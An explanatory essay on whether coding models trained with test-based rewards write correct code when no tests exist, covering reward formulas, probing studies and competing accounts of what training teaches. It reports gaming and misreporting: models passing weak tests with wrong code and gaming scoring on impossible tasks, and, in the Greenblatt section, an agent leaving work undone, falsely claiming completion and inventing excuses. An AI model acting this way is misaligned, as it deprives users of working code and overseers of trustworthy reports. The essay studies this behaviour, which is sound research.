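# Code quality of test-trained models when there are no tests

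## How models are trained on tests, and what it means for tests to be absent

A test-trained coding model is a language model that learned part of its programming skill from tests. Its developers ran the programs it wrote against tests and adjusted the model to make programs like the passing ones more likely. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward for passing every test the "standard recipe" for training software agents. People who use the resulting models often have no tests. They describe what they want and accept the code they get. It is an open question how good the code is in that situation, and what the training has taught the model to do there.

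### Unit tests and coding agents

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and compares the result with an expected answer. Suppose a function takes a list of delivery times and returns the median, the middle value when the times are sorted. One test might call the function on 30, 10 and 20 minutes and check that it returns 20. Another might call it on 40, 10, 30 and 20 minutes and check that it returns 25, since the median of an even number of values is halfway between the middle two. A test suite is a collection of such tests.

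A test suite covers only the inputs its author thought to include. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a project that generates tests for training, separates regular tests, which use typical and well-formed input, from corner cases such as empty lists and extreme values. It also describes the "oracle problem", which is that someone has to know the right answer before anyone can write a test. (An oracle is a trusted way to check whether a program behaves as required.) The right answer is easy to specify for a median, but nobody can write down in advance the expected output for a request to make a web page less confusing.

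A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The software around the model, called the scaffold, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the response is a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls until the model produces a final message.

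For an agent, having tests means being able to run a command that returns text showing which tests passed and which failed. Without such a command, the agent loop still works and the agent can still write and run its own checks (self-tests), but no outside signal marks the job as finished, so the model's own output ends the work.

### Learning from passes and failures

In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a grader scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Software suits this unusually well because a computer can run a program and get the same verdict each time. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, treats this as the basis of reward design in the field. A test-based reward is a score that depends on whether the model's program passes a set of tests.

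Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, used this reward in a simple form. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competitive-programming problems, the self-contained puzzles that programmers solve in contests. For each problem the model wrote a group of candidate programs. The researchers ran the unit tests on every candidate and gave it a reward R_i of +1 if it passed all of them and −1 otherwise. They then converted each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse the candidate did than the rest of its group:

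A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

Here mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If two of eight attempts at the median function pass, the rewards add up to 2 − 6 = −4, so the mean is −0.5. Each passing attempt lies 1.5 above the mean and each failing one 0.5 below it, which gives a variance of (2 × 2.25 + 6 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.866. Each passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of 1.5 / 0.866 = 1.73, and each failing one gets −0.5 / 0.866 = −0.58.

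Training then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It adjusts the probability of each token (a word or a fragment of one), using the same advantage for every token in an attempt. Training therefore reinforces a passing program's clumsy variable names as much as the line that solved the problem. Wang and colleagues also limit each update. Their training objective gives no further credit for raising a token's probability by more than 28 percent or lowering it by more than 20 percent.

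The size of the push depends on how rare success was. If a fraction p of the group passes, the formula reduces to √((1 − p)/p) for a passing attempt and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failing one. For a group of eight:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | no signal |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
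| 8 | no signal | none in the group |

In the top and bottom rows every attempt has the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers vary the formula. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a coding model that the company Cursor deploys in its own product. Its formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because when all the attempts are equally correct, dividing by a very small standard deviation would magnify trivial differences. Deployed models also learn from more than tests, and Composer 2's reward has extra terms for things like coding style and communication.

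Suppose one of the two passing median functions discards repeated values before it finds the middle one. Given the times 5, 5, 5, 1 and 2, it returns 2 instead of 5. Neither test contains a repeated value, so the faulty program passes both and gets a reward of +1 and an advantage of 1.73. Training reinforces it exactly as much as the correct program, because the only information the formula uses about a program is whether it passed.

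Fu and colleagues estimated how often their own tests let wrong programs through, using programs written by three language models. Their tests rejected 87.8 percent of the wrong programs, so roughly one in eight passed. The public tests of CodeContests, an older and widely used collection of problems, rejected only 47.2 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because Fu and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test they had, and so missed any wrong program that passed them all.

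Tests can also reject correct programs. Wang and colleagues took 1.72 million contest submissions already known to be correct or incorrect and ran them through the original CodeContests tests. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least nine in ten of the correct submissions. On such a problem, a group of eight will usually fall in the top row of the table, however good the programs are. Training on Wang and colleagues' improved tests instead of the originals produced a slightly better model. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark of programming problems, the share of medium-difficulty problems solved rose from 78.6 to 81.2 percent, and the share of hard ones from 32.9 to 34.0 percent.

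### Training on whole codebases

An agent that repairs or extends a large codebase learns from the same kind of signal. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical training task as a written description, an environment in which the code runs, and a verifier with two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has made the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should still pass afterwards, to check that the agent has not broken something else.

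*SWE-Master* (2026) also uses the all-or-nothing rule, with a reward of 1 if the agent's patch (its set of edits) passes every test of both sorts and 0 otherwise. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses +1 and −1 instead. Both scales yield the same advantages under the normalised formula, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

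Rewarding partial success is hard to get right. Xu and colleagues tried rewarding the fraction of tests passed, and performance collapsed during training. Most tests in a codebase are pass-to-pass, so most of that reward comes from leaving existing behaviour alone, and an agent that attempts the requested change risks losing more reward than it could gain. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open-weight model on 1,700 tasks. They avoided this problem by rewarding the fraction of target checks passed and cutting the reward to zero if any pass-to-pass test failed.

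In Xu and colleagues' experiments, training with the all-or-nothing reward raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0 to 34.6 percent. The benchmark consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and the model had one attempt at each.

In these set-ups, the tests that decide the reward are commonly hidden, so the agent can neither see nor run them while it works. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that explores the code, edits it, runs any checks it chooses and submits a patch. The hidden tests run only after that. Many of these models therefore normally train without seeing the tests that decide their reward.

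### Three ways for tests to be absent

A test-free setting is a task in which the model has no test suite or grader it can run, whether or not someone scores the work afterwards. This definition covers three quite different situations.

Tests can be absent while the model works, even if a hidden suite scores the result later. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a study at Microsoft, provides a clear example. Two production agents had to rebuild a data table, a component for web pages, in a different programming framework, using the original as the specification. In one condition, the agents had no access to the tests. They were told to check their work against the original and exit once they believed it was complete and correct. The researchers then ran 222 tests on the finished work. In the other conditions, the agents could run those same tests as they worked.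 The task description was byte-for-byte identical in every condition, and only the access to tests and the accompanying instructions differed.

In another, a person reviews the work. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches came from earlier benchmark runs, so the agents could not have known that a maintainer would read their code. Tests were not entirely absent, because in METR's main analysis the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Human reviewers are also noisier graders than test suites. When the maintainers reviewed 47 patches by human programmers, without knowing where the patches came from, they accepted about 68 percent, although the projects had merged all of them.

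Sometimes nobody ever checks the code. Someone asks for a script, runs it once, sees a plausible number and moves on. This must be common in everyday use, but researchers can't observe it directly, because measuring the code's quality means checking it.

Researchers can thus study only the first two situations, but this restriction matters less than it might seem, because a model's output depends on its weights and its prompt. If the prompt is the same in all three situations, the model will behave the same way in all three, whatever happens to the code afterwards. Its behaviour can differ only if the prompt differs, for example by including a cue that the model has learned to associate with being scored. Experiments can therefore vary the information in the prompt, including any cues that the code will be scored.

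Many published tasks give the agent only some of the relevant tests. The repository usually includes its existing test suite, which the agent can run to check whether it has broken anything. The tests for the new feature are hidden, so the agent can't run them to check whether the feature works.

### Correct, robust and maintainable

"Good code" can mean several things, and the evidence differs for each. Code is correct if it does everything the user asked. The median function that discards repeated values is incorrect, because repeated delivery times are normal. Code is robust if it handles unusual inputs well. Given an empty list, for example, a robust median function reports the problem clearly instead of crashing or returning a meaningless number. Code is maintainable if another programmer can read it and change it safely. A function that always returns the right median can still be hard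 to maintain if it consists of two hundred tangled lines.

The line between correctness and robustness depends on how much one reads into the request. According to arc42's summary, *ISO/IEC 25010*, the international standard for software quality counts implied needs as well as stated ones, and a user who never mentioned empty lists may well have expected the program to handle one. Maintainability is easier to distinguish. METR's maintainers had to give a main reason for each patch they rejected, and the form separated failures of core functionality and damage to other code from poor code quality, such as verbosity or disregard for the project's conventions.

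Passing tests is a proxy for correctness. It measures robustness only as far as the suite includes corner cases, and it hardly measures maintainability. Even for correctness, tests can be too strict or too lax. OpenAI observed in July 2026 that tests taken from open-source projects often check for one particular change, so a different, equally valid solution fails.

The three views of these models differ on what a model has learned from being rewarded for passing tests. It may have acquired a correctness target, the aim of writing code that does what the user asked, whether or not anything checks it. It may have acquired trained habits, ways of working that earned reward in training and that it repeats on cue, without adjusting them to serve any further aim. Or it may have acquired a grader-directed aim, the aim of writing whatever it believes a grader would accept. On a task with thorough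 tests, all three can lead to the same passing program and the same advantage. The question is which one governs what the model does when it has no tests to run.

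## The view that models have learned to aim at correct code

Developers reward passing tests because they want programs that work. On the most favourable view, the model learns to aim for correct code and still does so when there are no tests, although it has less information. The main argument for this view starts from the fact that developers commonly hide from the model the tests that decide the reward.

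### Why hidden tests favour general solutions

A model can't fit its code to tests it can't see, but it can guess what they contain. Suppose a model writing a median function guesses that the tests will use short lists. Instead of a general solution that computes the true median, it writes a shortcut that drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. This shortcut is always right for lists of three or four values.

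| Delivery times | General solution | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 10, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40, 10, 30, 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 10, 20, 30, 70, 90 | 30 | 40 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | crashes, because nothing is left to average |

If nine tests in ten use three or four values, the shortcut fails all the others, and the hidden suite has ten tests drawn at random, then the shortcut passes the whole suite with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The general solution always passes if the tests are correct. If a group of eight attempts has four of each kind and one of the shortcuts passes, five attempts pass in total, so each pass gets an advantage of √(3/5) = 0.77 and each failure −√(5/3) = −1.29. The general solutions average 0.77 and the shortcuts −0.77, so training moves the model towards the general solution even though one shortcut got the full reward.

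The variety of training tasks adds to the pressure to aim at correct code. A guess about how a median function will be tested doesn't help with the next task, which might be to parse dates or repair a login page. But the model can read each request, work out what the program has to do in each case, and write that. This procedure carries over because the tests, though different every time, usually follow from a requirement that the model can read.

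Training on hidden tests also gives a reason to expect models to keep aiming at correct code when there are no tests. An agent trained this way already has to decide for itself when the code is done, much as it does when a user supplies no tests.

A model's guesses about test authors also carry over to tasks without tests. If suites rarely include repeated values or empty lists, a policy of handling only the usual cases passes as often as full correctness does, and the formula gives both the same advantage. Such a policy can succeed because tests miss some errors; Fu and colleagues' tests let through roughly one in eight wrong programs. OpenAI also observed that some tests accept only one particular implementation, which rewards guessing what the author had in mind over writing an equally valid solution. Hidden tests therefore strongly encourage correctness on ordinary inputs, but they encourage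 robustness less and do very little to encourage code that another programmer can maintain.

### Success semantics

All of this concerns behaviour, whereas the claim that a model aims at correct code is about the internal states behind that behaviour. Success semantics, a theory in the philosophy of mind, offers a way to settle what such states are about. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore. His example was a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding them is useful if the caterpillars are poisonous and wastes food if they aren't. Ramsey suggested that we might therefore call the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. The condition under which the behaviour is useful determines what the belief is about, so identifying the belief doesn't require finding a sentence in the chicken's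 head.

J. T. Whyte developed the suggestion into a general theory in "Success Semantics" (1990). *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) states the theory as the claim that a belief's content is whatever guarantees the success of the actions the belief would cause in combination with the relevant desires. The desires matter because the same belief can lead to opposite actions. A farmer who wants the chicken dead feeds it the caterpillars, and a farmer who wants it alive sweeps them away. Both actions make sense only if the caterpillars are poisonous, so both farmers believe that they are.

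In the agent loop, some internal state leads the model to stop calling tools and send its final message instead of editing further. In training, stopping in that state was generally rewarded when the code did what the task required. By Ramsey's reasoning, the state amounts to a belief that the code is finished and working. It can't be a record that the hidden tests passed, because the model never saw their results. The same state probably influences other actions. For example, an agent that believes its median function is finished will call it from the next piece of code, which may fail its own tests if the median is wrong.

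The theory doesn't fit perfectly. An agent that is running out of steps may submit code that it thinks has only an even chance of being correct, and then the condition under which submitting succeeds is a poor guide to what the agent believed. The 2014 paper raises this worry with an example in which Ida half-believes something and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if it is false, so her action succeeds when what she half-believes is false. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) argues more broadly that the theory's problems remain after later philosophers' attempts to repair it.

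### Reading correctness inside models

If a model internally represents whether code works, researchers should be able to find traces of that representation. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, at every layer for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to find a direction in those numbers along which passing and failing programs differ. The probe can then score a new program without running it.

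Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for such a direction in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model a task with a correct solution, then the same task with a failing attempt, and extracted the main direction along which the hidden states differed. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call real software libraries, they used this direction to pick the correct program out of four in 50 to 56 percent of cases. When they relied instead on the models' own ratings of the code, they picked it at most 41 percent of the time.

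However, the correct program was always the benchmark's own solution and the wrong ones came from language models, so a probe could do well partly by recognising style. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested 576 variations of the method. The best one reached 71 to 77 percent on BigCodeBench, but the result depended heavily on the examples used to find the direction. When the examples came from tasks that a language model had made up, average accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 52 to 22 percent, no better than guessing. A direction fitted to pairs of programs that differed by a single small fault scored 83 percent on new pairs of the same kind, but 20 percent on the ordinary four-way choice. The models evidently carry information that correlates with correctness, but it doesn't look like one general-purpose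 signal.

A probe can also pick up task difficulty instead of correctness. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a 4-billion-parameter model's hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the code it went on to write would pass. The probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random passing case above a random failing one, was 0.88, or 0.84 after a correction for prompt length (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Because the model had not yet written any code and each task contributed a single attempt, the probe may only have recognised hard problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) makes similar predictions and reports that they get worse when the model reasons at length.

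Comparing attempts at the same problem removes most of this difficulty effect. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* for six diffusion models, which write code by revising a whole draft over several passes. The probe's peak AUCs ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82. In one model, the probe also separated programs that differed by a small edit, such as replacing < with <=, with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69, which style can't easily explain. Still, the probe barely beat a simple measure of the model's confidence in its own tokens, by 0.842 to 0.838.

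Coding agents come closest to the case at issue. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by two open-weight models on real codebases and ran the benchmark's tests on the code after every edit. A probe using only the model's hidden state predicted whether the current code passed, with an AUC of up to 0.83. Other probes predicted the outcome of edits better than chance up to about 25 steps before the agent made them, in runs with a median length of 52 steps. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the probes did no better than chance. Task difficulty could still explain part of the result, because code for a hard task tends to fail throughout the run. The output of any tests the agent ran could also explain part of it, because that output stays in the agent's context.

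### Detecting correctness and aiming at it

A signal that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by altering the signal and examining the code the model then writes. In steering, they add the signal's direction to the model's hidden states as it writes. Miglani and colleagues steered a model that had a pass rate of 43.3 percent without steering. Steering it towards "passing" lowered the rate to 38.8 percent, and steering it towards "failing" lowered it to 29.8 percent. Adding random directions of the same size made almost no difference.

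Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, got a similar result with a different method. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the researchers boosted the feature most specific to correct code. This repaired 4.0 percent of the wrong programs and broke 14.7 percent of the right ones. Since about 30 percent of the programs were right initially, boosting the feature would repair about three programs in a hundred and break about four.

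Removing the feature had a much larger effect, breaking 83.6 percent of the right programs, against 19.0 percent for a control feature. But the model then produced comments or empty text instead of code, which suggests that it needs the feature to write any code. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) similarly cautions that removing a different set of features in Gemma 2 may have lowered pass rates partly through general disruption. Tahimic and Cheng's error detector is also weaker than its F1 score of 0.821 suggests. F1 combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine. Because about 70 percent of programs were wrong, a detector that flagged every program would score 0.824.

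Their prompts also included the tests, and boosting the correct-code feature made the model attend more to those tests and less to the problem description, so the experiment is a poor guide to the test-free setting. The researchers found their features in the base model, and some kept their effect after instruction tuning. Silva and colleagues suggest that learning to predict code and later training on test feedback both contribute to the correctness signal. Finding a readable signal therefore doesn't prove that test-based reward produced it.

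Failed attempts at steering also don't refute the view that models aim at correct code. Miglani and colleagues point out that failing programs share a label but need different repairs, so a general push towards "correct" may contain no information about which line to change. A model could aim at correct code and still be unable to fix a particular program.

A better test of whether models aim at correct code would look at the decision to stop. Partway through a task, researchers could shift an agent's signal of whether its code works towards "not working", without changing the code. If the model uses that signal to pursue correct code, it should go back and look for the fault. If it finishes on schedule, the signal doesn't affect its decision to stop. Even a model that went back might be aiming only to satisfy the grader, since knowing whether its code works would also help it get the code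 accepted.

### Passing and working

The main objection to this view is that training rewarded code for passing tests, not for working. When the faulty median function that discards repeated values passed its tests, stopping there was a success by the only measure used in training. If what counts as success in training determines what a model's internal states mean, then the state that leads the model to stop means "this will pass".

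The best reply is that a success differs from the condition that brings it about. The chicken's success is not getting sick, but its belief is about caterpillars, not its stomach. Likewise, the model's success is passing the tests, but to pass them it has to be right about the code. Thousands of test suites for different programs have little in common except that working code generally passes them. The model also builds on its own earlier code, which has to work correctly in uses the original tests may never have covered.

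I think of this reply as stronger for beliefs than for aims.

The reply from success semantics gives good reason to think that the model has a state about whether the code works. It doesn't show that the model aims at correct code, because success semantics takes desires as given, and even a student who cares only about marks needs to know which answers are right. The reply is also weaker where test suites tend to omit the same kinds of input. If they rarely include repeated values, then "this works" and "this works on the inputs that tests cover" fit the model's past successes equally well. This is an instance of the general problem of indeterminate content.

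The probing studies have the same ambiguity, because their labels come from tests. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues define correctness as meeting the specification but measure it by running a test suite, and Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues acknowledge that tests are an incomplete proxy. A more informative experiment would run a probe on programs that pass their tests but are wrong, such as the faulty median, and check whether it scores them like working programs or like broken ones.

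### What the view predicts

If a model aims to write correct code, it should finish work even when nothing checks it. If a user asks for ten features and supplies no tests, the model should deliver all ten, including those whose absence a quick look wouldn't reveal. The code may still be worse than it would have been with tests, since a failing test exposes mistakes that the model would otherwise miss. Those mistakes should occur wherever the task is difficult. If stubs and skipped features instead cluster where nobody is likely to look, that would count against the view and suggest that the model has some other aim, or none. Software libraries that agents build without an oracle to check their output against are a natural place to look for this pattern.

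On this view, the tests a model writes for its own code should check what the request requires. The model should work out the expected answers from the request instead of copying the program's output. For a median function, for example, it should work out independently that 5, 5, 5, 1 and 2 give 5. The tests should concentrate on the parts of the code most likely to be wrong. When a test fails, the model should find out whether the code or the test is wrong instead of just loosening the test until it passes. The view doesn't require a test file for every task, because a one-line change may not need one.

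Effort should also stay constant when the model believes that nobody will grade the work. This is the view's riskiest prediction, because every attempt in reinforcement learning had a grader, so training never rewarded care without one. A test of the prediction has to change only the information about grading and keep the request the same. A user who calls a script disposable has asked for less, and a model that aims to do what the user asked may rightly do less. If the model checks less or leaves more undone when only the information about grading changes, its effort depended on the prospect of a grade as well as on the request.

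## The view that models have learned habits that paid in training

Habit can produce careful work in a model that isn't aiming for correct code, and careless work in one that isn't trying to fool anyone. On this view, when there are no tests, the model's code is good to the extent that the habits rewarded in training happen to suit the task.

The habits are mostly working practices, such as when to run a check, how to handle errors, when to stop and what to put in the final message. A coding model's tasks vary too much for everything it does to be habit.

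### How a habit differs from a pursuit

Suppose every training environment needed a certain set-up command before any program would run. A model could learn to start every session with that command. On a user's laptop, the command fails because it refers to a folder that doesn't exist there. If the model has learned a habit, it runs the command anyway, perhaps several times, and then carries on. If it has learned to get the environment working, it reads the error message, finds out what the laptop needs and does that.

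A habit persists when the context makes it pointless, and it doesn't adapt to achieve any further result. Persistence alone is weak evidence of a habit, since someone who keeps locking the door after hearing that the neighbourhood is safe may simply not believe it. The response to an obstacle is better evidence, because a model acting out of habit will tend to repeat the behaviour or stop, while a model pursuing a result will look for another way to achieve it.

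Whether a model learns a fixed response or learns to work out what each task calls for depends on its training tasks. A fixed response is enough if the same action is rewarded on nearly every task, and working out the reason each time would add nothing, but the model has to read the situation if the rewarded action varies from task to task.

The line between having a habit and pursuing a goal can blur, because habits can attach to goals as well as to actions. Someone in the habit of exercising will find a gym in an unfamiliar city, which takes planning. Likewise, a model could have a habit of getting failing tests to pass, which it starts when it sees a test fail and carries out with some ingenuity. More varied training could also tie habits to finer details of the situation, until they look much like the pursuit of a goal from the outside.

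### Why reward need not become the goal

Reward only determines how a model's weights change and need never appear in the model's input, so a model trained with reward does not necessarily pursue it. Training can strengthen reasoning about the score only if a passing attempt included such reasoning.

Training that selects for high reward need not produce models that seek reward, because it also selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward. If every rewarded program in training worked, then the training record is as consistent with a model that aims to write working programs as with one that aims for reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people want food, sex and company, and many use contraception.

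This argument shows that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that a trained model aims for reward. It isn't evidence that models learn habits rather than an aim to write correct code, because reward could have reinforced either. It also doesn't rule out that models exploit bad tests. A model that hard-codes the expected answers may have learned to do so because it passed tests in training, without aiming for a high score.

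The argument is also weaker for language models than for simpler learners. A game-playing program that starts from scratch has no concept of reward, so early training can't strengthen any thoughts about reward. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about graders and scores, so it can reason about them from the first reinforcement learning task. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight as some of their reinforcement learning progressed.

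Some also dispute the argument's scope. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, records the objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for algorithms that predict reward and plan to obtain it. Coding models usually learn by a different method, which makes the model more likely to repeat what succeeded, but they may have picked up planning towards rewards from the human writing they learned to imitate.

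Training on varied tasks could favour a model that aims for reward in general, just as it could favour one that aims for correct code. *Physics of RL*, which studies how reward-seeking emerges in toy models, formalises this argument. The argument depends on what the model learns on one task carrying over to the others. The discussion around that work also leaves open the possibility that training could instead favour drives specific to one context, because such a drive may make the best strategy there easier to find and learn.

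### Catching every exception

A program raises an exception when it can't carry out an operation, such as turning the text "n/a" into a number. The program then stops unless some part of the code catches the exception. A model might learn to catch every exception so that its programs never crash.

Catching an exception and continuing is sometimes correct. Suppose a user asks for a script that reads a thousand delivery records, skips any that it can't read and prints the median time. If one record has "n/a" where the time should be, the script should catch the exception and move to the next record, as the user asked.

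Later the user renames the column that holds the times. Now every record raises an exception, and the script skips all thousand. The median function receives an empty list and raises another exception, which a second catch handles by returning 0. The script then reports a median delivery time of 0 minutes, which is less useful to the user than a crash with an error naming the missing column.

A hypothetical example shows how tests could teach this habit. Suppose that in five of 100 training tasks, catching every exception turns a failure into a pass, for instance because the program tries to write a log to a folder that doesn't exist in the test environment. In two others, it turns a pass into a failure because the tests check that bad input raises an error. In the remaining 93, the result is the same either way.

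| Policy | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Net gain over never catching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every exception | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Catch only where appropriate | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Training rewards catching every exception more than catching none, but it rewards catching them selectively most of all. A model should keep catching every exception only if it can't tell which ones to catch, or if two tasks in a hundred are too few for it to learn the difference.

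One way to test for the habit is to tell the model that the script must stop with an error on any unexpected input. A model that aims at correct code should then leave out catches that keep the script running, and so should one that aims to please a grader who will read the request. If the model still adds them, even though it can write the script without them, habit is the better explanation.

### Declaring success after one green run

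The second candidate is the habit of stopping at the first passing test result. This can be sound for the median function. If the self-test covers odd and even lists, repeated values and an empty list, with expected answers worked out by hand, one run is enough because the function always gives the same output for the same input.

Relying on a single test run is unsound for a program whose behaviour varies between runs. Suppose two parts of a program update the same total at the same time, and an update is lost in one run out of five. A single run passes 80 percent of the time, but ten runs in a row would all pass only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), so repeating the test would probably expose the fault. If the hidden tests also run the program just once, the faulty version is rewarded four times in five.

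Limits on the length of an attempt could strengthen the habit. Suppose that 90 percent of programs pass the hidden tests when the model stops at the first green run. Further checking raises this to 92 percent for attempts that finish, but 5 percent of the attempts that include it run out of steps and score nothing. The overall pass rate with checking is then 0.95 × 0.92, or 87.4 percent, so training favours stopping even though checking improves the programs. A user who sets no limit would prefer the checks, but a model that learned the habit under the limit would still stop early.

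Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) includes an anecdote in which passing tests did not show that the work was done. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed trivially because the code they ran had not changed. In its report, the model described keeping the old functions as a choice made for backward compatibility.

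### Two readings of Greenblatt's catalogue

The failed conversion is one of many problems Greenblatt reports. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip parts that were harder or whose completion wasn't immediately apparent. It was reluctant to test a whole program end to end and preferred narrow unit tests it could be confident of passing. In one case, a set-up script printed errors showing it had failed, and the model reported only that the task was done.

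These are Greenblatt's own impressions, mostly of Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6, and he gives few figures for how often the problems occur. He often runs agents unsupervised for long stretches on very hard tasks, and he expects fewer such problems when someone works closely with a model on ordinary software. His list is therefore better evidence of the forms these failures take than of how common they are. He also gave about a 70 percent chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year.

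Much of this behaviour looks like habit. Greenblatt instructed the model to work thoroughly and resist its tendency to stop early, but it often stopped early anyway. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, the model cited time constraints that did not exist, and when asked about this, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to exit. It also typically admitted at once, if asked, that it had not completed the full instructions. If the model were seeking the user's approval, learning that this user disliked the behaviour should have changed it. Its ready admissions would also be odd if it were trying to get unfinished work accepted.

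The rival reading is that the model is adapting to what it expects a grader to reward. A user's annoyance is weak evidence of how a grader in training scored similar work, so a model that aims to satisfy such a grader could reasonably ignore it. Some details of the catalogue also look more like pursuit of a grader's approval than a fixed response. Greenblatt's scaffold let the agent exit only by printing a statement that it had completed a checklist, and the agent sometimes printed the statement when it was false. When he blocked one excuse for missing work, the agent gave others, calling the work a documented limitation, a matter for the future, or beyond the budget. The model also responded much more readily to a hint from a human than to a finding from an AI reviewer.

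That last group of details is the hardest to explain as habit. A defender of the habit view can say that each excuse is a separate habit, and that when one is blocked the model uses the next. This is possible, but it becomes less plausible with each new obstacle the model gets around. An informative test would use an obstacle unlike anything in training, for which the model could not have learned an excuse.

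A model trained against a judge will probably learn what that judge tends to reward. The habit view is compatible with this, and with models using that knowledge in settings that look like graded exercises. The disagreement is over whether they also use it during everyday work. A model trying to please an imagined judge of user satisfaction should stop the behaviour, because that judge would see the complaints in the conversation and mark the work down. The training judge may instead have rewarded something cruder, such as a long list of completed items. A model can learn to produce the list and keep producing it without considering each time who will read it.

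Greenblatt's own interpretation lies between the two. He describes the overall tendency as seeking to appear successful, but suspects that much of it, perhaps most, comes from a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training and have no single coherent aim behind them. He also cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, which gamed the scoring on impossible tasks about 20 percent of the time despite clear instructions not to. The instructions should have removed the reason to game the scoring, but they did not eliminate the behaviour. To tell how much the model adapted to them, we would need the rate for the same tasks without the instructions.

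### Unchecked work, self-tests and ungraded effort

If the model works from habit, what it finishes should depend on how closely the task resembles its training. Asked for ten features with no tests, it may build all ten because it has learned to work through lists, or it may stop after six because one of its own tests passed or the session has grown long. What it leaves out should depend on such cues. Telling the model that someone will inspect the last four features should make little difference, unless it has also learned to respond to such warnings.

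On this view, the model would also write self-tests by routine. It would write them where it wrote them in training, and in much the same form whether the code is trivial or risky. A one-line change might get an unnecessary test file, while a delicate change to a payment system gets the same few easy examples. The model might work out the expected answers independently or copy them from the program's output, depending on which practice training rewarded. It would stop working once the test passed, even after the user had explained why that test can't detect the likely fault.

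The habit view and the correctness view lead to largely the same prediction about effort when nobody will grade the work. A habit that does not depend on grading should continue without it, so steady effort would fit both views. A drop in effort would count against a correctness target, but habit could still explain it if wording typical of graded tasks had become a cue for careful work. Changing the wording while keeping the information the same would help show whether such a cue is the cause. If a plain statement that a hidden suite will score the code has no effect, but the familiar layout of a benchmark task restores the extra checks, then the model is responding to the layout rather than to the prospect of a grade.

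## The view that models work for a grader, even one that is not there

A model trained on hidden tests has no access to what its grader will check, so training may teach it to predict those checks and write code to satisfy them. If so, it could do the same on tasks that nobody will grade.

Code written for an imagined grader can still be good. A model that imagines a thorough grader will make its median function handle an empty list, because a thorough grader would test that case. The code's quality depends on whether the model imagines a grader at all, how strict that grader is, and how much of the work it checks.

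This view is correct only if models assume there is a grader when the task doesn't mention one, and if their guesses about its preferences change what they write. Models' written reasoning provides some evidence that they assume a grader. Testing whether that assumption affects their code requires an experiment that changes what a model believes about its grader.

### Metagaming

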